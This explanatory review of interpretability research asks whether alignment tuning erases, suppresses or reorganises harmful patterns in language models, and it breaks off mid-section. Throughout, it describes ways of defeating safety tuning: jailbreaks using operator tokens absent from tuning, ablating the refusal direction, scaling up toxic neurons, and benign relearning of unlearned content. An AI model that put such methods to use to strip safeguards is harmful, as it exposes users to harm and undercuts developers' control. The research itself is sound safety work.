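# How harmful and aligned behaviours coexist inside language models after tuning

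## What tuning changes, and how to tell whether a harmful pattern is gone

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn such a network into a chat assistant in two phases. During pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Post-training, which covers all later training that shapes behaviour, turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users as an assistant. Alignment tuning is the part of post-training that aims to make the model safe and helpful.

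A chat model normally refuses to write a blackmail letter, though the base model it was tuned from would probably have continued one. Researchers disagree about how tuning produces this change. It may erase the patterns behind such text, leave them in place but untriggered, or turn them into something else. The answer affects how far we can rely on a model's good behaviour under hostile prompts or after further training.

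### From web text to chat assistant

The pretraining objective rewards only accurate prediction, whether the text is a recipe, a racist forum thread or a con man's lies in a novel. A network therefore learns how toxic, deceptive and villainous writers write, along with everything else.

Web corpora contain plenty of such material. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier for harmful pages, built from 258,000 documents from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web) and the cleaned corpora C4 and FineWeb. For each of five kinds of harm, the classifier marks a page as safe, toxic or topical, meaning that it discusses the harm without committing it. For example, a history of antisemitism would be topical, while an antisemitic pamphlet would be toxic. Many developers remove some of this text before training, but their filters don't catch all of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report*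 (2026) describes removing pornographic and similar content, as well as sensitive personal data, from the training data of Beam, a recent language model, but leaves detectors for individual harms to future work. Beam's developers also trained a separate safety model from the same pretrained checkpoint and merged its behaviour into the final model.

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers write or collect good answers to instructions, and the network trains on them with much the same next-token objective as before. Preference training follows. In the older form, which *Value Drifts* (2025) sets out, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips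 the reward model and works straight from pairs of answers. For a prompt w, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|w) / π₀(y⁺|w)] − β log [π(y⁻|w) / π₀(y⁻|w)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy made before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls when the model gives the preferred answer more probability than the copy did, and the rejected answer less.

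In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. *WildTrace* (2026) names Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a widely used version. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the extra critic network that earlier methods used.

All of these methods score the model's output. None explicitly rewards the network for deleting anything, and the constraints that keep it close to the starting model favour small changes. This gives some reason to expect harmful patterns to survive tuning, but training could still overwrite them by accident, and outputs alone cannot show whether it has.

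The stages also build on each other, so comparing a base model with its finished chat model shows their combined effect. To separate the effects of each stage, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. Few studies of harmful patterns separate the stages in this way.

### What there is to look at inside a model

For every token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, or vector, which researchers call the residual stream. GPT-2 medium, a small older model that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, opened up to study toxic language, uses 1,024 numbers per token and 24 layers. Each layer reads the vector x and adds something to it:

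new x = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

Attention carries information from one token to another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately and consists of simple units called neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it fires, and a value vector v, which it writes into the stream when it does. The strength of firing depends on the dot product of x and k, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

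In a toy example, the stream holds three numbers, x = (3, 1, 1), and a neuron has k = (1, 0, 2) and a v that makes an insult more likely. The dot product of x and k is 3×1 + 1×0 + 1×2 = 5, so the neuron adds 5 times v to the stream. If an earlier layer changes slightly, so that x arrives as (1, 1, −1), the dot product becomes 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. With the original transformer's activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron then adds nothing and no longer makes the insult more likely, even though its k and v have not changed.

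Single neurons are awkward to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects this with the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more features (concepts it tracks internally) than it has dimensions, provided that each is active only rarely. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the residual stream associated with a concept or behaviour. The dot product of the residual stream vector x with such a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A common way to find a direction is to average the residual stream over one set of prompts and subtract its average over a contrasting set. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for truthfulness and for refusal.

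A direction that changes a model's behaviour may be only part of what produces that behaviour. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives refusal as an example. A single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing, while other structures that also matter for refusal go unnoticed.

### Removal, suppression and reorganisation

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, distinguish three possible effects of fine-tuning against an unwanted capability, and later work has kept returning to this distinction. Fine-tuning might delete the capability, add a minimal transformation on top of it (which they call a wrapper), or amplify another capability that overrides it. For harmful patterns, these possibilities are best defined by what an experimenter would find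 in each case.

When tuning removes a harmful pattern, nobody can read it out of the network or trigger it, and teaching it again takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Even unusual prompts should fail to trigger it.

When a pattern is suppressed, its mechanism stays in the model, but ordinary inputs no longer activate it. The silenced neuron above is a small example. We should then still be able to detect the pattern inside the network, trigger it artificially, and restore it with a little further training. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, could work by steering the stream back to where the old mechanism responds.

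Reorganisation means that the machinery stays but changes its form, its triggers or its overlap with other abilities. If this has happened, a direction taken from the base model may do little in the chat model, even though a new search in the chat model finds one that works. Du and colleagues found that post-training left the truthfulness direction almost unchanged, whereas in the same models the refusal direction of the base model bore little resemblance to that of the chat model. Refusal is hardly a harmful pattern, but the comparison shows what reorganisation looks like and why a study of the chat model alone would miss it. If a harmful pattern now shares parts with useful abilities, trying to remove it should also damage those abilities.

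These outcomes can occur together in a single tuning run, which might remove a few facts, suppress a style of abuse and reorganise whatever made the model play villains.

### Knowledge, ability and disposition

Much of the disagreement about what models retain comes from conflating knowledge, ability and disposition. Knowledge about harm includes what a slur is, which mushrooms kill and how a phishing email works. Ability means being able to produce harmful output, such as a convincing phishing email. Disposition is a tendency to produce such output when nothing in the prompt calls for it. A good content moderator has the knowledge, probably has the ability, and lacks the disposition. An alignment team would presumably be pleased with a model like that, so finding knowledge of harm in a chat model is weak evidence that tuning failed.

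In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept text on dangerous biology out of pretraining. The resulting models durably lacked the facts but could still use them when a prompt supplied them. Other groups had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack after safety tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of what was filtered. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a propensity such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both sets of results.

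A model can know more about a harmful behaviour and yet show less of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding text from the abusive forum 4chan to pretraining made toxicity easier to detect in the model's activations, but also made the base model more toxic. The model became less toxic once the experimenters steered it away from toxicity.

Another reason to treat dispositions separately is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour across many areas.

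Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a simple linear readout at some layer recovers the right answer, whether or not that answer reaches the output. By that standard, a tuned model keeps a harmful ability as long as the computation runs somewhere inside it. A critic could fairly object that it is strange to call something an ability if it has no route to the output. That objection is weaker if a route is easy to rebuild, which experiments can test.

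### Tests of presence

The simplest way to test whether a pattern is still there is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations x as input. The probe learns a weight vector w and a number b from labelled examples, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, and outputs σ(w·x + b), the probability that a comment is toxic. If it classifies new comments well, the activations contain information about toxicity.

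Some of that success may belong to the classifier. The standard check, which Barez and colleagues describe, trains a second probe on the same inputs with random labels and takes the difference in accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A failed probe is no easier to interpret than a successful one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three claims that people often merge: that information is present, that a linear probe can decode it, and that decoding it takes little effort. A linear probe's failure refutes only the second. A more powerful probe might succeed, but it might do so by constructing the concept on its own from scraps of information, and Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can do this even from noise.

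Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid the need to pick a concept in advance. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum over a large learned dictionary,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which only a few of the strengths f are above zero for any one token. Each dictionary entry is a latent with a direction d, and researchers guess at its meaning from the texts that activate it most. A crosscoder trains one such dictionary on two models at once, so that the latents of a base model and its chat model line up for comparison.

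An SAE's dictionary only approximates the model's activations, sometimes poorly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Which latents an SAE contains also depends on its training data. SAEs trained on pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. So failing to find a latent for a harmful pattern is weak evidence that tuning removed the pattern.

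A deeper problem with presence tests is that a network may carry information it never uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the SAE latents that a probe for true and false statements relied on in the chat model Gemma-2-9B with the latents to which the model's own answer was most sensitive. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting latents that appeared in both changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, against 6% for latents that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar gap for plain regression probes, which decoded their target even though intervening along their directions had the wrong effect or too little effect. A probe that can still read toxicity from a chat model therefore shows that the information survived, but not whether it affects the model's choice of words.

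Knowing that a pattern is present can still be enough for some purposes. For example, a monitor that checks a deployed model for danger only needs a signal that correlates with the danger, whether or not the signal causes it.

### Tests of use

To find out whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers change the network while it runs. Ablation takes something out. To ablate a direction w, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

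x′ = x − [(x·w) / (w·w)] w

In the earlier toy example, ablating the direction (1, 0, 2) from the vector (3, 1, 1) leaves (2, 1, −1), whose dot product with that direction is zero. If a behaviour disappears after ablation, it depended on what the ablation removed. If it persists, we can conclude little, because the network may hold a second copy of what was removed or have another way to produce the same output.

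Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". An experimenter runs both, then reruns the France prompt with one component's activations taken from the Italy run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching does not identify information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. An experimenter can also transplant activations between a base model and its chat version to see whether the recipient still responds to them.

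Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream and observing the output. Of these methods, it gives the most vivid results, and they are the easiest to over-interpret. Du and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmless requests. The model refused none of them, but after they added the refusal direction, it refused all 100. This shows that the direction can produce refusal, but not that the model had been close to refusing the harmless requests. The same caution applies when adding a "villain" direction to a chat model produces villainous text, since the addition may have put the network into states that no real prompt produces.

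Evidence from ablating a restraint is harder to dismiss in this way, because ablation adds nothing that could supply the missing behaviour. When Du and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the same model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. However, they detected refusals only by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a reply, so the other replies may not have been competent harmful answers.

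Many candidate patterns fail at this stage. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as interpretability researchers, reports that several agents found latents that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but that very few of those latents worked reliably for steering.

Such tests are harder to use on harmful patterns, because ablating a pattern directly is informative only when the behaviour occurs, and a well-tuned model mostly does not behave harmfully. Researchers have to restore the behaviour by steering, by patching or by disabling whatever suppresses it, and must then show that they uncovered a pattern already in the model. They can compare the direction they chose with a random direction of the same size. If the random direction produces the same bad behaviour, the effect is not specific to the chosen one.

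### Tests of recovery

Recovery tests measure how much training it takes to bring the behaviour back. Jain and colleagues found in small models that a few steps of further training could revive a capability that seemed lost. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a similar result from machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget chosen material. The model's score on that material fell from 78.90 to zero after unlearning, and relearning raised it to 78.21. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can sometimes undo unlearning, restored nothing here, so an experimenter who tried only that method would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

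A tuned model may relearn a harmful pattern quickly because tuning only suppressed it, because the pattern is easy to learn, or because the model already has most of the abilities the pattern requires. The test therefore needs a comparison model that never had the pattern. If the tuned model needs 50 steps to learn it and the comparison model needs 5,000, something survived tuning. If both need 50, the result shows only that the pattern is easy to teach.

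Under brief retraining, an unlearned model can recover either more or less of the removed content than a model built without it. In *UNO* (2025), which deals with image generators, models that had unlearned a handwritten digit recovered less of it than a model built without that digit. With photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than its comparison model. Telling these cases apart required testing the comparison models as well as the unlearned ones.

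The choice of training data can help show whether a harmful pattern is gone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that regain unlearned content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. If that data contains none of the unlearned content, the content must have come from inside the model.

Good comparison models are scarce because each must be pretrained from scratch on text without the pattern. O'Brien and colleagues did this at 6.9 billion parameters. Their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing biology, whereas further training usually undid earlier safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) consider such controls out of reach for most researchers and use invented facts instead. No model can have learned about a novelist who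 does not exist, so its activations on questions about that novelist show what ignorance looks like. Their measure separated invented authors from Harry Potter in all ten models they tried.

That substitute works for facts, but it is much harder to invent a form of cruelty or deceit that no pretraining text contains. Even with a proper control, relearning speed may show little about a disposition. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove harmful material, and found that these models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. If a model that saw little toxic text becomes toxic about as fast as one that saw a great deal, relearning speed cannot show whether tuning removed the second model's toxicity or only suppressed it.

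## Small models whose abilities are known in advance

Nobody has a full list of what a commercial base model can do, so it is hard to tell whether tuning destroyed any of those abilities. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they had chosen. They wrote an ability into the weights or trained it in on artificial data, fine-tuned the model on a different task, and then checked how much of the original ability remained.

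Fine-tuning could delete an ability, amplify a competing one, or leave the original running and add a wrapper that changes only the ability's result, for example by negating it.

To make their linear-readout standard for a capability precise, they split each input into a part i, which indicates what task to perform, and a part d, which holds the data. A model M has the capability f if, for every input that calls for f, there is some layer l at which

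Readₗ(M(i, d)) = f(d)

where Readₗ is the readout at that layer. The definition applies only within a stated range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, for example, even though it gets larger numbers wrong.

### Counting one letter, then another

Some of the models came from Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Jain and colleagues compiled a program that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string. The network has three layers, and an observer can see it counting because all of its attention goes to the a's.

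Compiled weights are unnaturally clean, so the team also trained models of about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random until only letters remain. Special tokens before each string specified a task, such as counting the a's.

They then tuned both kinds of model to count b. In some of the tuning data they planted a coincidence, so that every string had exactly q more b's than a's. A model that can already count a's has an easy way to fit such data. If f(x) is the number of a's, it can learn

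answer = g(f(x)), with g(n) = n + q

and never count a single b. Suppose q is 3. A string with 4 a's then has 7 b's, and the model correctly answers 4 + 3 = 7. If we now give it a string with 4 a's and only 2 b's, it still answers 7.

The grammar models, for which q was 1, could behave this way. In one run, b was the letter to count in only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining. After 10,000 steps of tuning, the model counted b with 100% accuracy when the coincidence held and 0% when it didn't. Its accuracy at counting a had dropped from 100% to 17.5%. From its outputs, we would conclude that tuning had largely wiped out the old ability.

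The size of this drop depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and on how familiar b was from pretraining. The table shows how accurately models still counted a after 10,000 steps of tuning on data in which the coincidence always held. Before tuning, they had all scored at least 99.9%. The pretraining learning rate was 10⁻³.

| Learning rate in tuning | b in 0.1% of pretraining counts | b in 10% | b in 30% |
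|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 15.2% | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 17.5% | 13.5% | 41.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3% | 51.6% | 97.6% |

A model that already counts b well can use that ability more and leave its counting of a mostly unchanged, which is the amplification outcome. A model that has hardly ever counted b has to build on its counting of a instead.

### Finding the old count

Jain and colleagues pruned the tuned models to test whether the ability to count a remained inside them. To a first approximation, deleting a neuron lowers the loss on a task by the dot product of the neuron's weights with the gradient of that loss. They computed this number for the task of counting a and set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. In models whose pretraining data rarely included b and which were tuned at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a and lowered accuracy on b. In the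 compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a by over 60%. The pruned model still gave many different answers, so it was not simply repeating one common number. Deleting a few neurons is very unlikely to create the ability to count, so this is strong evidence that the ability had survived tuning.

Linear probes supported the same conclusion. In most of the tuned models, a probe could predict the number of a's at each layer about as well as in the original model.

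The team also introduced reverse fine-tuning, which retrains the tuned model on its original task and measures how quickly it recovers. The control, a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and never a, needed 4,500 steps to count a perfectly, and did so only at the larger of two learning rates. Tuned models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, even at the smaller rate. Those that had rarely counted b took about 3,000 steps. That is not much faster than the control, and the pruning result is better evidence for these models.

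Safety training targets a behaviour directly, so learning to count b's is a poor stand-in for it. The team therefore also trained models to give a wrong answer, the number of b's, when the task was to count a's. Probes could still recover the count of a's, and reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as before.

The researchers also built a small-scale jailbreak. Three different command tokens meant "count". In pretraining, one of them appeared with every letter and the other two appeared only with *a*. The researchers then tuned the model to count *b*, using only the first token. Afterwards, the model failed to count *a* when given the first token, but still counted it perfectly when given either of the others, provided that it had often counted *b* in pretraining.

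### When the old ability did suffer

Tuning sometimes damaged the original ability, mostly at high learning rates. Probes lost accuracy on the count of "a" in grammar models tuned at the higher rates, especially those that had rarely counted "b". A compiled model tuned at a rate of 10⁻² recovered its counting when retrained with very small steps, but one tuned at 10⁻¹ did not recover even with somewhat larger steps. Another compiled program, which sorts letters and picks out the fifth largest, was more easily damaged. Tuning at 10⁻³ distorted its sorting step, whereas tuning at 10⁻⁴ left the sorting intact and changed only which position the model read out.

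Deletion is therefore possible, though here it came from steps large enough to scramble the computation. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) produced more selective deletion in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses such as "x₁ and x₅ and x₈ are all true", then tried to erase one clause while keeping the others. In such networks, an experimenter can read each clause directly from the weights, without a probe.

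Two common unlearning methods stopped the networks from recognising the clause but barely changed the weights that encoded it. The change was at most 0.017 on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Training on examples of the clause brought it back in a median of 7 epochs (passes through the data) for one method and 10 for the other. The third method, distillation, trained a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. The student's weights were unrelated to the original's, at about 1.0 on the same scale. The student needed 17 epochs to learn the clause from examples of it alone, and failed to learn it within 60 epochs from the full original dataset, which the other networks managed in about 10. Distillation appears to have removed the clause, but only by encoding everything else anew.

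### Stories without twists

Counting letters is very different from writing, so Jain and colleagues repeated their tests on language models of 91 million parameters. They trained these on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and labelled for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. Then they tried to fine-tune the models to stop writing twists. The mildest method continued training on stories without twists. The harshest also paired such stories with an instruction to include a twist, which taught the models to ignore that instruction.

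The team used a classifier with 92% accuracy to estimate how many generated stories contained a twist. After the harshest tuning, 12% did, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. The team then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the tuned model's stories contained a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

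This is the fairest comparison in the experiment, because both models start from the same point. The milder method left 44% of stories with a twist at the higher learning rate and 69% at the lower one, so there was less to revive. The measurements are also noisy, with one model falling from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300. The loss on stories with twists, a smoother measure, fell quickly in all the tuned models and never got as low in the control.

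Probes on the tuned models' activations could detect whether a story had a twist nearly as well as before tuning. However, recognising a twist is only part of being able to write one, so the retraining results are better evidence about the ability that tuning targeted.

### A synthetic version of refusal

Unlike these tasks, the one Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) designed for *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* involves refusal. They observe that the combination of verb and object makes a request dangerous. "Design a bomb" is dangerous, while "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. In their artificial version, an operator token stands for the verb and specifies a rule for replacing each symbol in a string with another. The string, which again comes from a grammar, stands for the object. Certain combinations of operators and strings count as unsafe, and safety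 tuning teaches the model to respond to them by repeating a single "null" symbol, which stands for "I can't help with that".

They compared supervised tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning that raises the loss on unsafe answers. All three taught the model to refuse nearly every unsafe input and to carry on with the safe ones. To see what had changed inside, the team averaged the activations for safe inputs and for unsafe inputs at each layer, and measured for each new input x

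τ(x) = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average

which is positive when x lies nearer the safe average. After tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers, and stronger tuning methods pushed them further apart. The unsafe cluster had also stretched out. A single direction accounted for 62% of its variance, against 12% for the safe cluster.

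Tuning changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, so an input x now produces Wx + ΔWx. In these small models, ΔWx was close to zero for safe inputs, so the model processed them as before. For unsafe inputs, ΔWx was much larger and pointed in directions that W itself hardly produced. The change thus acts as an addition to the original model that takes effect mainly on unsafe inputs, which fits the earlier idea of a wrapper. Scaling up ΔW after supervised tuning made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

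Successful jailbreaks kept the attachment from activating. One attack used operators that were absent from safety tuning but named the same rules as operators that were included. This imitates translating a dangerous request into a language missing from the safety data. Under this attack, the model tuned with DPO at the higher learning rate carried out unsafe instructions with 96.1% accuracy, and the supervised one with 100%, so tuning had clearly left that ability intact. The attack produced activations similar to those for safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them.

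The team found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using simple requests made of a verb and an object. Llama-2's base model did not show them. Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of tuning.

### From toy tasks to large models

Both studies by Jain and colleagues are early results, and their account of tuning is best treated as a hypothesis about large models. The part with the most support from other work is that abilities that seem lost return quickly with further training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret edited out of a language model came back after one to three steps of training on it, about as fast as in the unedited model. A probe could read the secret perfectly throughout.

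The 2023 study also warned that developers might accidentally remove a safety wrapper by tuning on a task that seems unrelated. Kodama and colleagues saw something like this in their networks, where training only on other clauses often revived the erased one. The weights retraced the path of erasure almost exactly, which random drift would not explain. In language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless text with a similar sentence structure revived forgotten content better than text on the same topic, so a developer who screens tuning data by topic could miss the risk.

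Recovery speed alone is not enough to tell whether retraining taught a model an ability or brought out one it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for this distinction.

The neatness of the wrappers is less likely to carry over. Adding a constant to a count is a very simple correction, so it is unsurprising that a few neurons can hold it. In GPT-2, by contrast, preference training against toxic text adds an offset spread over many layers. The 2023 experiments also cover only tuning on a small dataset at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, so long reinforcement learning runs may change a model more.

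Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separable safety component in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They took the main directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version, then tuned the aligned model further on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new update along those directions gave better maths and more harmful answers than keeping an equally large random part. When they tuned on a mixture of the two and removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and maths skill fell together.

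They also report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with the separate clusters found in 2024, because two clouds of points can have clearly different centres and still spread out along mostly the same directions. In that case, a monitor could tell safe inputs from unsafe ones, but removing the unsafe directions from the network would also damage its useful abilities.

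## Toxic language in GPT-2 and larger models after preference training

In January 2024, Lee and colleagues examined how tuning affects a model trained on ordinary web text instead of artificial data. They located neurons in GPT-2 medium that promote toxic language, then used DPO to train the model to avoid such language. They concluded that DPO leaves these neurons intact but makes small changes elsewhere that keep them from firing. Later work has supported part of this conclusion.

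### Neurons that promote toxic words

The team first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in a comment. It classified 94% of the validation comments correctly, so its weight vector W gives a direction in the stream associated with toxicity.

A probe only reads the stream, so the next step was to find weights that write in the same direction. An MLP neuron with key k and value v adds this to the stream x:

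contribution = GeLU(k·x) v

GeLU is GPT-2's activation function. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, but small negative numbers come out slightly below zero. If we write m for GeLU(k·x), the neuron adds m(e·v) to a word's score, where e is the word's vector. Ranking the vocabulary by e·v therefore shows which words the neuron promotes when it fires, whatever the prompt.

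Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to W. One neuron in layer 19 promotes curse words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". They also reduced the 128 vectors to a few main directions. One covered general abuse, another covered sexual content, and a third consisted mostly of sexual words about women.

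To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, the researchers subtracted each one from the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts designed to draw out extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. The average score was 0.453 with no intervention, 0.305 after subtracting the value vector of the layer-19 neuron, and 0.245 after subtracting the probe's direction. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

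### How DPO works, and what GPT-2 trained on

DPO's loss comes from the older kind of preference training, in which a model maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of the model in training, π, has moved from that of the original, π₀. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes β as the price of that movement. The best model under this objective has a simple form:

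π(y|w) = π₀(y|w) × exp(r(w, y) / β) / Z(w)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt w, and Z(w) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In other words, the best model is the original one tilted towards answers with a high reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(w, y) = β log [π(y|w) / π₀(y|w)] + β log Z(w)

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(w), so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The difference in reward then depends only on probabilities that we can compute, which is why DPO can skip the reward model. DPO assumes that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(reward of y⁺ − reward of y⁻). If Δ is log [π/π₀] for y⁺ minus log [π/π₀] for y⁻, the loss given earlier becomes −log σ(βΔ).

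The DPO loss depends only on the gap Δ between the preferred and rejected answers. Doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one gives the same loss as halving the preferred answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the probabilities of both answers could fall during training while the gap between them widened. Lower toxicity after DPO therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has become better at writing the polite alternative.

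For GPT-2, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation of each sentence was the one GPT-2 wrote when it always took the most likely next token. They generated the rejected continuation with PPLM, a method that shifts a model's activations during generation so that a classifier detects more of some attribute. The classifier here was their own toxicity probe. This design makes the experiment clean but also rather easy. The two continuations differ mainly along the direction the probe had already found, so we should expect training on them to move the model along that direction.

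Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with perplexity at 23.34, so DPO reduced toxicity more than any of the subtractions did, with about the same loss of fluency. Before tuning, GPT-2's most likely next word after "Holy" was a swear word. After tuning, it was "cow", and the swear word fell to fourth.

### Many small changes and one offset

DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Every parameter, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. Yet those neurons fired much less than before on the same prompts.

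The input to the toxic neurons had changed. At layer 19, the residual stream had moved in a consistent direction for every prompt the team examined, a shift they call an offset. A neuron activates when the residual stream has a positive dot product with the neuron's key, and the offset moves the stream out of the regions where the toxic neurons activate.

In a simplified example, the residual stream x has only two numbers, and a toxic neuron has key (1, 0) and value vector v. When x = (0.5, 1), the dot product of x and the key is 0.5 and GeLU(0.5) is about 0.35, so the neuron adds about 0.35v to the stream and makes toxic words more likely. If earlier layers shift x by (−0.7, 0), to (−0.2, 1), the dot product becomes −0.2. GeLU(−0.2) is about −0.08, so the neuron subtracts about 0.08v and makes toxic words slightly less likely.

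The source of the shift is less obvious, since no weight moved far. Lee and colleagues traced much of it to the value vectors of neurons in earlier layers, most of which had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. Most neurons are inactive at any given moment, and with GeLU an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation. Multiplying a small move by a negative activation reverses its direction, so it adds to the offset. In the toy example, 10,000 inactive neurons with an activation of −0.1, whose value vectors had each moved by (0.0007, 0), would together produce the whole shift of 10,000 × (−0.1) × 0.0007 = −0.7.

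Preference training should also shift the final hidden state in a similar way for different prompts. The gap in log-probability between two possible next tokens equals h·(e⁺ − e⁻), where h is the final hidden state and e⁺ and e⁻ are the tokens' output vectors. The most direct way to widen the gap is to move h along e⁺ − e⁻, whatever the prompt. If the rejected tokens are nearly always abusive, these differences should have much in common. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore approximates DPO as adding a single shared direction to the hidden state. The equation for the gap is exact for one pair of tokens, but extending it to all of DPO's effects on a model is a local approximation.

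### Turning the toxic neurons back up

If the toxic neurons are still intact after preference training, it should be possible to make the model toxic again without retraining it. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven of these neurons by ten. This raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before preference training, without worsening perplexity.

They explain this as enlarging the regions in which the neurons fire. Their formula, which omits bias terms, doesn't quite support that, because multiplying a key by ten cannot change the sign of k·x. In the toy example, −0.2 becomes −2 and the neuron stays off. Scaling the key can amplify the neuron only on inputs where the offset has not turned it off completely. For example, a dot product of 0.2 becomes 2, and the activation rises from about 0.12 to 1.95.

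The test is good evidence that a few surviving neurons can still make GPT-2 toxic, but much weaker evidence that DPO had made the model polite by silencing them. Amplifying the same neurons might well have made untuned GPT-2 more toxic too, but the team didn't report testing that, or amplifying randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

### Whether the penalty explains the small changes

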